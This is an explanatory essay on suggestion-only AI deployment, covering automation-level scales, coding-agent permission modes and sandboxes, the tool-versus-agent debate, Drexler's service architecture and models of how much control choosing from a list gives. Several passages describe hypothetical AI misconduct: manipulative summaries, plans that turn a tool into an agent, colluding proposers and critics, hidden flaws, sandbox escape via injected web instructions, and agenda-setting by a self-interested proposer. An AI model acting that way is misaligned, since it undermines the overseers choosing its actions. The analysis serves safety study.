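# AI Proposes, Humans Choose: Options-Based Deployment and Its Limits

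## What does it mean for an AI to propose and a person to choose?

In options-based deployment, also called suggestion-only deployment, an AI system only makes proposals. It might suggest a treatment for a patient, a repair to a computer program or a new setting for a furnace, but nothing happens until a person picks or approves a proposal. The AI system is the proposer, and the person who picks, approves or rejects its proposals is the chooser. The proposals in front of the chooser at one time form the option set, which sometimes includes "do none of these."

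Most people already use software that proposes options and lets them choose. A navigation app, for example, shows three routes, and the user picks one. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term prospects of AI, proposes the same division of roles for far more capable systems. Companies that sell AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) have built versions of it into their products.

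### Who does which part of a decision

A decision made with the help of AI has four steps. Someone or something has to generate the possible actions, evaluate them (predict what each would lead to and how good that would be), choose one or none, and carry out the choice. A navigation app generates routes and does much of the evaluating, since it shows an arrival time for each. The driver chooses a route and drives it. In a driverless taxi, software does nearly all of these steps once the passenger has named a destination.

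In options-based deployment, a person makes the choice, but who generates the options, evaluates them, and carries out the chosen one is left open. The AI usually generates the options. Evaluation is often shared, though a chooser in a hurry may simply accept the AI's ranking. Who carries out the choice varies most. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) grades chemistry laboratories by how much they leave to software. At the advisory level, the system proposes procedures, and a human selects and executes every action. Two levels higher, machine-generated procedures run the equipment while a human authorizes the key steps. Chemists have a choice in both laboratories, but those who measure out the chemicals by hand have extra time to notice that a quantity looks wrong. When a machine carries out the procedure, the chemist's authorization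 may be the last check.

Proposals reach people in four common forms. The simplest is a single suggestion that the person can refuse or ignore. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a paper on how much independence machines should have when they work with people, gives the example of a grammar checker that suggests corrections as a person types and makes them only if that person approves.

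A navigation app lists routes and the driver picks one. The mathematician Ingo Althöfer built chess players that worked the same way: programs computed a handful of candidate moves, and a human made the final choice. *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support* reports that these combinations played clearly better than their components, but the programs of that time were far weaker than today's.

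A proposal can also be a whole plan. A travel assistant might draft a week's itinerary and, once the traveler approves it, book every flight and hotel in it. That one approval covers many actions, including some that the plan describes only in outline. The assistant could instead ask before each booking. The traveler then knows exactly what each approval will do, but has to answer many more questions and can't easily tell from one hotel reservation whether the whole trip makes sense.

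### Approving, selecting and watching

A person can choose by approval, which means saying yes or no to one proposal, or by selection, which means picking one from a set of two or more. Someone approving a proposal only has to decide whether it is good enough to accept, and may never see a better alternative. Selection takes more work because the person has to compare the proposals with one another. If all of them are bad and the set leaves out "none of these," the person still has to pick one.

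Letting a system act while a person watches is different from having it propose options for a person to choose from. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* describes a warehouse robot that moves stock around a fenced building by itself, though supervisors can override it. The robot keeps working if its supervisor goes to lunch, whereas a grammar checker that only suggests edits leaves the text unchanged until the writer accepts one. A supervisor also has to notice a problem before stopping it, and some actions, such as sending an email, are over before anyone can step in.

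A timed veto falls between approval and watching. The program announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone objects in time. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks picking from a list, approving one target and a timed veto as separate levels of control. On a screen, a veto can look just like a request for approval, with the same proposal and the same two buttons, but if nobody presses either button, the program acts under a timed veto and does not act when it needs approval.

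### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for such arrangements comes from work on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles remotely and set out ten levels, from the human doing everything to the computer doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the levels in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), roughly as follows.

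| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Selects |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Selects |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Accepts or refuses it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | May veto |
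| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterward |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | May ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program so determines | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Options-based deployment covers levels 2 to 5. The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, because a system at level 6 carries out a proposal that no one has answered, while a system at level 5 does not.

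Papers word the levels differently, so a level number alone can be misleading. In the version in *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018), the computer offers a restricted set of alternatives and recommends one at both level 4 and level 5. The difference is that the human implements the choice at level 4, while the computer does so at level 5.

Short lists of options are common in at least one field. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the scale to 36 systems in which software and a human analyst explore data together, and found that 20 offer the analyst a few options. One of the reviewed systems presents several design alternatives in one module and a single recommended next step in another, so a product's level on the scale can depend on which module someone is using.

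The scale also doesn't account for how much a person approves at once. The traveler who accepts a week's itinerary and the traveler who accepts one hotel booking are both at level 5. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly addressed this by dividing automation into four stages (acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding, and executing the decision), which designers can automate to different degrees. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and calls the one-dimensional scale "mind-limiting." A single line from human control to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman treats them as two dimensions and wants designers to aim for a high degree of both. A program that writes a thousand lines of code unaided but needs a person's approval to publish any of them is much easier to place on Shneiderman's two dimensions than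 on the older scale.

### Five roles for the user

A newer scale, made for AI agents, starts from the person's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They name five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate each role with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

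A user acting as an operator plans and does the research, while the agent supplies search terms and summaries. If the agent suggests an action unprompted, it waits for the user's approval. A user acting as a collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, splits the work with the agent and can take over any part. A user acting as a consultant comments on the plan and steers the reading, but the agent leads, and the user may be unable to take control or edit the output directly.

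An approver sees the plan only for information. The agent works alone and goes back to the approver when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

At the "approver" level of the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, one step short of full autonomy, the agent makes most choices without asking. An agent that must get a yes before every action has low autonomy and belongs near the operator's end of the scale. In the paper's example of the approver level, the agent has already settled on a casual, bullet-pointed report and asks the user only to confirm it. The agent offers other formats to choose from only if the user refuses. An agent that treats its user as a consultant might instead have asked what the report needed to do.

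Feng and colleagues also count another AI as a possible user, so their approver need not be human, whereas the chooser in options-based deployment is always a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organizations build for themselves, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for describing agents, have since taken up the five roles. Readers of such documents should check whether the "approver" is a person and how much of the agent's work the approver approves.

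Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. The agent in their example has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels of autonomy. Designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let an agent that can only call a calculator run unsupervised in the background. Low autonomy does not make an agent harmless, though. They judge that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs only a simple approval to do so.

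### A coding agent and its sandbox

Coding agents combine most of these arrangements in one product. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and change files, run commands and reach the network. Suppose a developer asks one to replace an outdated software library in a company's billing program. The agent reads the code, then has to edit a dozen files, download the new library and run the program's tests. A bad edit could break the billing, the download could contain malware, and an open network connection could carry passwords out of the company.

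Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has several permission modes. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it explores the code and writes a plan, and in ordinary sessions it cannot edit the program until the developer approves. The developer can rewrite the plan first. When approving it, the developer can also choose whether to keep approving each edit or let the agent continue while a second model checks its actions. Switching modes takes a keystroke and changes the agent's autonomy but not its capability, since the model and its tools stay the same.

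Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* warns of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to permission requests as they answer more of them. Part of the remedy is a sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent may act freely. The operating system enforces the limits, so they do not depend on the model's good behavior. Claude Code's sandbox has one boundary for files and another for the network. Without the network boundary, an agent following malicious instructions hidden in a web page could send out any secrets it was able to read, and without the file boundary, it could alter files elsewhere on the machine and escape the sandbox. In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

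The remaining prompts arise when the agent needs something from outside the sandbox, as useful work often requires. In the billing job, the agent can edit the project's files and run its tests without asking. But if fetching the library means contacting an unfamiliar server, the sandbox blocks the connection and the agent has to ask. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex, the company's coding agent, also asks before running a command that needs wider permissions, editing outside the permitted folders, visiting a new website, or making certain calls to outside applications. The user can approve the action once. In an account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) explains that the user can instead approve that type of action for the rest of the session, which covers actions the agent has not yet proposed.

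A sandbox and an approval rule are separate controls, and either can exist without the other. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a setting under which Codex never asks for approval. When that setting is combined with a sandbox, the agent has firm limits, but no person chooses what it does within them. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recalls that before OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows, Codex users there had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access.

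An agent working inside its sandbox is not in options-based deployment. The person accepted the boundary in advance and afterward decides only about exceptions. Increasingly, a person does not decide those either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026, with a second model reviewing actions in the user's place. Anthropic has since extended this default to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, except for organizations with a special configuration for health data. Developers whose sessions start in auto mode have to switch to Manual mode if they want to answer permission requests themselves.

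## Why might leaving the choice to people make capable AI safer?

A developer who approves a coding agent's commands can catch its mistakes one at a time. Some writers on AI think the same arrangement could also let people use systems much more capable than themselves, even if nobody could be sure what goals those systems had.

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2012 for a single program that displays its answer instead of acting on it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler described a broader version in which many AI systems propose plans and criticize one another's, and people choose among the results.

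### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted to build a "Friendly" AI, an agent whose goals would be safe for humanity. Karnofsky thought it had neglected an option much safer than any agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints that part of his critique.

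Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The program gains nothing when the user follows its advice, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky calls software like this a tool, whereas an agent takes actions to maximize something. He reduces each kind of software to two instructions.

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the existing data to calculate which action would score highest on a chosen measure | The same |
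| 2 | Summarize the result for the user, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions score well | Execute the action |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can swap the agent's second step for the tool's. Karnofsky thought this was possible for practically all software at the time. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on television but could just as easily have listed its top candidates with their scores. Developers make the same swap today when they change a coding agent's permission mode.

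Karnofsky's tool differs from the kind of "oracle" the Singularity Institute discussed, which has its own goals and answers questions from inside a box that people hope will contain it. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately. People could also use a tool to test an agent's proposed goals before building the agent.

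One objection to Karnofsky's proposal was that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. Karnofsky answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement, stop, and leave a better tool. Another objection was that a program has to gather data to score its options, and gathering data is already a way of acting. He answered that his tool would treat its data as fixed, and if it needed more, it would propose collecting it and explain why. People could stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection once those had proved reliable.

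Karnofsky took more seriously the reply that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to release an agent for that reason would also ignore a theory of how to make agents friendly, so the remedy was to stop such people. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, develops the related argument that agents will outcompete tools.

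### What the summary leaves to the machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that most software acts without suggesting anything first, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. His larger objection was that the tool's second step is much harder than it sounds. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences. Someone who asks for a cancer cure and gets a DNA sequence may have to take it on trust.

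Programmers could require explanations that people understand, but then the program may choose its explanation for the effect it has on them. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient gives up and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar point in *Tools versus agents* (2012). Suppose people ask a tool to prevent human suffering, and it offers to kill everyone or cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, but people choosing between the tool's plans would pick the second. Armstrong expected a worse list in practice, with many variations on killing or lobotomizing everyone and perhaps no good plan. Even that list would be useful, because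 the programmers would see that they had described the goal badly.

A real plan would consist of steps such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, and people would depend on the tool's summary to know where the steps led. Armstrong concluded that producing a good summary is nearly the whole problem. If the tool scores a summary by whether people later agree that it was accurate, the summary of a plan that changes people's minds until they agree would score very well.

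Armstrong also considered what happens when people can stop a plan partway. People would abandon a plan to murder people one by one after the first few deaths, so a tool that ranks plans by their success would not rank it near the top. The tool would favor plans that people never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late. Armstrong judged the tool slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much."

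### Scoring advice as if people had already accepted it

Much of Armstrong's argument depends on how the program scores its plans. Drexler distinguishes advice optimized to produce a result from advice optimized to produce a result *if people accept it*. In the first case, a plan's score is roughly the value of following it multiplied by the chance that people will accept it, assuming that a rejected plan achieves nothing. In the second case, the score does not depend on the chance of acceptance.

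| Plan and description | Value if followed | Chance of acceptance | Score for actual results | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, honest description | 100 | 30% | 30 | 100 |
| Plan A, misleading description | 100 | 90% | 90 | 100 |
| Plan B, honest description | 60 | 90% | 54 | 60 |

A system that maximizes actual results would choose the misleading description of plan A. A system that uses the last column would still choose plan A, but it would have no reason to prefer either description, since the two tie. Conditional scoring removes a motive for manipulation, but the designers still need another way to make the summaries accurate. Drexler accepts that avoiding bad options depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment.

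The score has to assume that people carry out the whole plan, not only that they approve it at the start. Otherwise, a plan that they would abandon halfway still scores badly, and the system again has a reason to favor plans that nobody will stop. A reader's comment under Karnofsky's text raises a related choice between predicting what would happen if people carried out an action and predicting what would happen if the program displayed that action as its answer. Only the first prediction leaves out how people would react to the answer.

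Since people often can't express what they want as a single number, Drexler would have the system offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks. It could drop any option that is worse than another in some way and better in none, and leave the remaining trade-offs to the person.

Commercial pressure could undo this safety benefit. Drexler warns that if developers compete for users, the most popular systems may be the ones that give seductive advice. A company that trains its system on how often users accept suggestions puts the chance of acceptance back into the score, even if its engineers didn't intend to.

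### Many systems with separate jobs

Karnofsky wrote about one program and one user, while Drexler expects advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task. Machine translation is his example of how a system can have broad knowledge without broad goals. Translating well requires knowledge of history, sports and chemistry, but the task is still to turn one piece of text into another.

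*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) divides the work of large projects between people and AI systems. Rival generative models propose plans and criticize them. People choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems that compete to find problems and discuss the options. Specialized agents carry out the plan in small steps, while other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

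A company that wants to build a factory, for instance, might ask several models for designs and discard most of them. Its managers would compare the rest with help from models that had checked them for cost overruns and safety problems. Once the managers had chosen a design, one system might order steel and another might schedule the construction crews, each with a budget and a deadline. A monitoring system would alert the managers to a missed deadline, and they could change the design.

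*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's retrospective on his essays, compares this approach with the way people already run big projects. Spacecraft have reached the Moon even though no single person understood everything about them. He also uses the comparison to argue that correcting the system need not be a struggle, since a sensible plan includes ways to revise it.

Drexler holds that AI systems with superhuman ability could fill every role in this arrangement except that of the people choosing. The classic fear is that such systems would seek power whatever their goals were, because almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. Drexler agrees that this would be a danger in systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but he denies that high ability requires such goals. A system with a bounded job does better by using less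 money and time, and it has nothing further to pursue when the job ends.

That denial rests on the idea that intelligence can be separated from agency. *Agenty AGI: How Tempting?* (2022) defends this idea with the slogan "The smart part is not the agent-y part." The essay treats software as more agent-like when its goals cover more areas and reach further into the future. It also expresses some sympathy for the opposite expectation, that developers will want fairly agent-like systems at about the time services reach human level.

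Drexler argues that people would still keep the choice when AI systems decide better than they do, because a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He concedes that people will hand over decisions where speed matters most, as in missile defense and high-frequency trading. Long-term strategy leaves more time, and in an emergency a leader could still choose quickly from a short list of options.

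### Could the systems work together against people?

If the proposers and critics all colluded, the managers in the factory example would see a set of bad designs and a unanimous recommendation. Drexler thinks designers can prevent such collusion. His 2019 report lists five conditions that make collusion easier and five that make it harder, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds a sixth condition, about communication, to each list.

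| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part | Use several competing proposers |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Add varied critics, any of which could expose a bad plan |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They differ, and some have opposed aims | Give proposers and critics conflicting objectives |
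| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows through a few channels | Connect only the parts that need it |
| They face repeated decisions and see one another's actions | Each decision stands alone and most actions are hidden | Use fixed models that keep no memory between problems |
| All of them know these circumstances | They lack shared knowledge of the situation | Give each system only what its task requires |

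Suppose three models propose factory designs and five others look for flaws. A proposer can hide a dangerous flaw only if all five critics stay silent about it, because a single report would alert the managers. If the models remember nothing from earlier projects, none of them can reward a critic for past silence or punish it for reporting a flaw.

Adding critics helps much less if they are all alike. If each of the five independently had a 30% chance of missing or hiding the flaw, all five would do so about 0.24% of the time (0.3 to the fifth power). If the five were copies of one model that always reacted alike, the figure would stay at 30%. A company that runs copies of a single model under different instructions therefore gets little variety, however many copies it runs.

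Drexler assumes that designers can control what information reaches each system. A common objection is that extremely capable systems could cooperate without exchanging messages, because each could work out that others like it exist and predict how they reason. Drexler replies that systems clever enough to infer this would also infer that systems unlike them exist, including competitors and hostile judges, and would see that collusion was risky. He quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who complained that the argument for robust collusion makes many unstated assumptions.

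Critics argue more explicitly that two systems with quite different aims might both do better by taking resources from people and dividing them than by exposing each other. Their differences would prevent this bargain only if their aims conflicted so sharply that neither would accept a share, or if honest reporting served them better. Drexler relies mainly on the second possibility, so the reward for exposing a bad plan has to matter to the system reviewing it.

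Engineers can check several of his conditions directly. They can count the critics, cut channels and erase memories. Objectives are harder to inspect, and a critic trained to find flaws may have learned something slightly different, such as finding only the flaws its trainers would notice.

### Is planning already a way of acting?

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that a powerful planner would remain a mere tool. Solving a hard problem means searching a vast number of possible plans, and a sophisticated planner might start by planning the search itself, including how to get more data and computing power. It could take harmful steps before it showed anyone a plan. Human approval covers only what happens after the plan is presented, so the planner also needs limits while it plans, such as a sandbox and a fixed supply of computing power.

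Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube to illustrate how much a strong planner may have to do. Computer scientists took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They had to invent new methods and run them on a cluster of computers. A planner that outdid them would need to do original research and write its own programs, which is far more than scoring a list of routes. But this doesn't show that the planner would care what people did with the answer.

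Drexler replies by dividing a planner into separate jobs. A system for engineering design would discuss the customer's wishes, turn them into technical specifications, then generate, simulate and score candidate designs. None of these jobs includes improving the system itself or steering the wider world. Developers would also select components that do their jobs efficiently, and anything else a component did would waste resources. This selection should remove behavior that wastes time or money, but it would do less against an unwanted aim that doesn't affect performance until the component gets an opportunity to act on it.

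In a 2022 review of research plans, Nate Soares of MIRI objected to Drexler's idea of splitting AI into separate services. He argued that either the services would lack the core of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem, which is how to get a capable system to pursue what its makers intend. Soares says he was responding to an imagined version of Drexler and may have Drexler's view wrong.

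In the scheme Drexler's essays describe, AI services can be highly capable, because their roles limit what they do, not how able they are. He accepts that individual systems may be untrustworthy and wants safety to come from the way they check one another. The disagreement is then whether one very capable system could propose plans that outwit both the systems that critique them and the people those systems advise. This is hardest to rule out when a plan is too complex for people to check.

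Soares also expects someone to build a more unified system, which will become uncontrollable before people using separate services can protect themselves. Better oversight inside Drexler's arrangement would not help with that. Drexler agrees that well-behaved AI is not enough, since careless or malicious people may deploy something dangerous. He argues that lasting safety needs strong defenses against such systems.

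### The plan to set the planner free

Armstrong's later argument, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), does not assume that the AI has hidden aims. Suppose people ask a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources and, if it is very intelligent, may be the most useful one. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal."

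The plan could be less obvious. It might include copying the tool's software into another program, or it might work only if people keep asking the tool for advice and always follow it. In the second case, the tool would be steering events even though people formally made every choice.

Readers objected that people can ask for a finite task and tell the system to stop afterward. If someone asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells, it doesn't give directions to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest one plan and stop limits the tool but not what the plan contains. He also granted that he had shown the problem only in a toy setting, and that working out how far it applied to real systems was a much longer project.

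Companies already face this choice. If a manager asks for the cheapest way to process invoices, an AI could reasonably suggest that it process them without approval. The suggestion isn't deceptive and may be correct, but accepting it would give the AI more authority. People can guard against this by deciding separately on any proposal to expand the AI's authority, or by excluding such proposals from the options. Exclusion works only if reviewers can recognize such a proposal inside a long plan.

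### Do the separate jobs matter?

Some of Drexler's critics think his arrangement differs less from a single agent than he believes. A single agent can also work to a budget and a deadline, and it can write out its plan for people to read, as one model does in Claude Code's plan mode. And splitting up the work doesn't guarantee that people can change its direction. Corporations divide work among many people, and outsiders often find it very hard to change a corporation's goals.

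As critics point out, budgets and readable plans don't require several systems. But separation can add a second opinion from a system that did not write the plan, and an executor that has no authority to change it. Both benefits disappear if the systems share blind spots or can rewrite one another's instructions. Drexler himself says that the conditions under which a collection of services avoids behaving like an agent need further study.

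Karnofsky needs a stronger premise than Drexler does, namely that the planner itself has no goal that depends on how people respond to its answer. In 2012 he could point to programs like Google Maps, whose programmers had written the scoring rule. Today's language models learn from text and feedback, and their developers can't tell from the code what goals a model has learned. His premise may hold for a particular model, but it now needs evidence.

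Drexler's scheme can work even if some planners have bad aims, provided that enough critics are independent, people listen to them, and nothing acts without authorization. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* still counts deceptive models and systems that exploit flaws in their instructions among the risks, and treats them as problems for engineers and governments to solve. To reject the scheme, Soares needs the stronger claims that a capable planner will probably acquire dangerous aims and that it could then get its plans past everyone else. If only the first is true, requiring approval still removes the planner's quickest route to causing harm.

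Existing products have only parts of Drexler's arrangement. Claude Code's Manual mode usually gives the person no rival proposal or independent critic, while auto mode has a critic but leaves the person out of most decisions.

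## How much control does picking from a list give?

Suppose the managers in the factory example can build any one of four designs. They wrote none of the designs, and each one settles thousands of details that they will never look at. Choosing gives them some control over the factory. Simple models can estimate how much, and also show how much depends on whoever drew up the list.

### The information in one pick

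Information theory measures choices in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one of k options conveys at most log2(k) bits, which is 1 bit for two options, 2 bits for four and 4 bits for sixteen. Doubling the length of the list raises this maximum by only one bit.

A reader of Drexler's essays turned this into an objection. A proposal for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes of information, and people need time to read and think about each one. It would hardly ever be worth reading more than, say, four billion proposals, and picking one out of four billion conveys only 32 bits, or four bytes. Nearly everything in the chosen plan would come from the system that wrote it. The reader suggested that people compare two proposals at a time and let the system revise its work after each choice. Four billion proposals, shown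 in pairs, would yield two billion bits.

The argument also works at a realistic scale. Someone with time to read 100 proposals could pick the best one, which conveys 6.6 bits, or compare 50 pairs, which conveys up to 50 bits. A single pick would convey 50 bits only if the list had more than a quadrillion proposals.

This is a good objection to choosing once from a long list and leaving the rest to the AI. It is weaker against Drexler's full scheme, in which people also set the goal, choose again as the work goes on and change the plan partway. Managers who make 200 decisions during construction, with four options each time, convey up to 400 bits. That is far less than the roughly 32,000 bits in a four-kilobyte plan, but the managers don't care about most of those, such as the part numbers of the bolts. Bits also measure how finely people can specify a result, not how much is at stake, and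 refusing to build a chemical plant beside a school takes only one bit. The objection matters most when a plan contains many details that people care about but that the AI has no way to know and nobody asks them about.

People can also say what they want before they see any options. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopper who can do both. The shopper first sends an assistant a message about their preferences, and a more precise message takes more effort. The assistant then shows a list of products, and the effort of searching it grows with the logarithm of its length. If the assistant simply samples products that fit its best guess about the shopper, the approach that takes the least effort is sometimes to search without sending a message, and sometimes to send a partial message and use the list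 to cover what it left out. In an example with 15 dimensions of preference, the best list has 15 products, although the growth rate quoted in the paper gives a number closer to 10.

A better-tuned assistant gives extra weight to what the shopper said. In that case, under the model, the shopper does best to rely entirely on the message or entirely on the list, whichever takes less effort per bit of information. For a factory, a page of requirements may therefore give more control than another dozen designs to choose from.

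Real picks usually convey less than the maximum, because people tend to agree about which options look good. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to choose among 16 AI-generated drone designs, so a pick could have conveyed up to 4 bits. Their picks conveyed between 2.0 and 2.8 bits (converted from the natural logarithms in the paper's formula), depending on the group and on how the researchers displayed the designs.

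### How much better is the option that looks best?

A pick that conveys two bits can still improve the result a good deal. Suppose the true quality of the proposals follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the chooser picks the one that seems best. Let r be the correlation between how good a proposal seems and how good it is, so r is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for someone who guesses.

With both measured in standard deviations from their averages, true quality equals r times the impression plus an error that has nothing to do with the impression. Picking the best impression out of n gives, on average, the expected maximum of n random draws. The error averages zero, since the chooser could not see it. The expected gain over taking a proposal at random is therefore

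gain = r × (expected maximum of n draws).

| Options | Expected maximum | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |

If the true costs of possible factory designs have a standard deviation of $10 million, managers with r = 0.5 save about $5 million on average by choosing among four designs and nearly $8 million by choosing among ten. A good enough judge can save more with four designs than a mediocre one saves with ten. If reading ten designs instead of four tires the managers so much that r drops from 0.5 to 0.33, they save no more than they would with four.

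The formula also assumes that the proposals vary independently in quality. If half of the variance in quality comes from something all the proposals share, such as the same forecast of demand, only the other half differs between them. The gain from choosing among four proposals at r = 0.5 then falls from 0.51 to 0.36 standard deviations.

A flaw that every option shares is worse, because choosing among the options can't remove it. Suppose all four designs rely on the same wrong flood map, and the mistake makes each of them three standard deviations worse. The managers still gain about half a standard deviation by choosing well, but the design they choose is three standard deviations worse than it would have been with a correct map. Ten more designs based on the same map would have the same flaw. Someone has to notice the mistake and refuse the whole list, or get a design from a source that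 used a different map.

The bell curve also doesn't account for proposals that look excellent *because* of a flaw, such as a design that is cheap because it omits a safety valve. A longer list is more likely to include one, and someone choosing by price will pick it. Ranking by an automatic score that misses similar flaws would lead to the same mistake, but across far more proposals.

### When the author of the list has other aims

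So far the options have come from a random draw. A proposer with its own aims would instead choose what to put on the list, a situation political scientists have studied since the 1970s. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes local referendums in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. The official, called the agenda setter, wants the largest budget that will pass.

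The same reasoning applies to one manager and one AI system. Suppose a manager wants to spend $4 million on automating an office, and the proposals come from a vendor's system trained to increase sales, whose best result would be $10 million. If the manager refuses, the office spends nothing. The manager dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and $8 million and nothing are both $4 million from the ideal, so they are equally bad. The system offers $8 million, or a dollar less to break the tie. The manager accepts freely and is no better off than before the system was introduced.

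The fallback determines how far the proposer can go.

| Spending if the manager refuses | Most the manager will accept | Manager's distance from the ideal of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 (no change) | 2 |

Romer and Rosenthal write that a worse status quo makes for a greater threat. In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The department will demolish the old bridge anyway, so its condition shouldn't affect the best size for the new one, but voters with a dangerous old bridge will approve a more expensive replacement. A company that has dismissed the staff who used to do a job by hand is in a similar position, because if it refuses the AI's proposal, nobody does the job.

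They also found, to their surprise, that voters can be better off when the official may spend a moderate amount without asking them. If every dollar needs approval, the fallback is zero, so the official can threaten to close the schools. In the office example, letting the system spend $2 million without approval would raise the fallback to $2 million and cut the final amount from $8 million to $6 million. Requiring approval for everything can therefore weaken the approver if refusal leaves them with nothing.

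A longer list doesn't give the manager more control if the same proposer writes all of it. The vendor's system could offer $8 million, $9 million and $10 million, and the manager would still pick $8 million. Changing who can add to the list, or what happens when the manager refuses it, does help.

If the list leaves out "none of these," the system can fill it with plans that all cost $10 million or more, leaving the manager worse off than with no project. Including the option but making it unpleasant to use has much the same effect. If refusing causes a delay that bothers the manager as much as another $2 million of misspending, the manager will accept any plan that costs up to $10 million.

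A manager who can make a counter-offer can change the proposal's 8 to a 4. The manager has to know what to ask for, which is easy when the proposal is one number and much harder when it is a factory design. Changing one line of a plan may also break another part of it.

Drexler's rival proposers give people the most control when the proposers' aims conflict. If a second system wanted to spend $6 million, it would offer that amount, and the first could not win with anything higher. If the second system instead wanted to spend nothing, each would have to offer a plan closer than the other's to the manager's ideal of $4 million, so competition would push both toward that figure. But two systems that both want $10 million, and don't care which of them gets the contract, can both offer $8 million. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between agenda setters would remove all of their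 power or only part of it.

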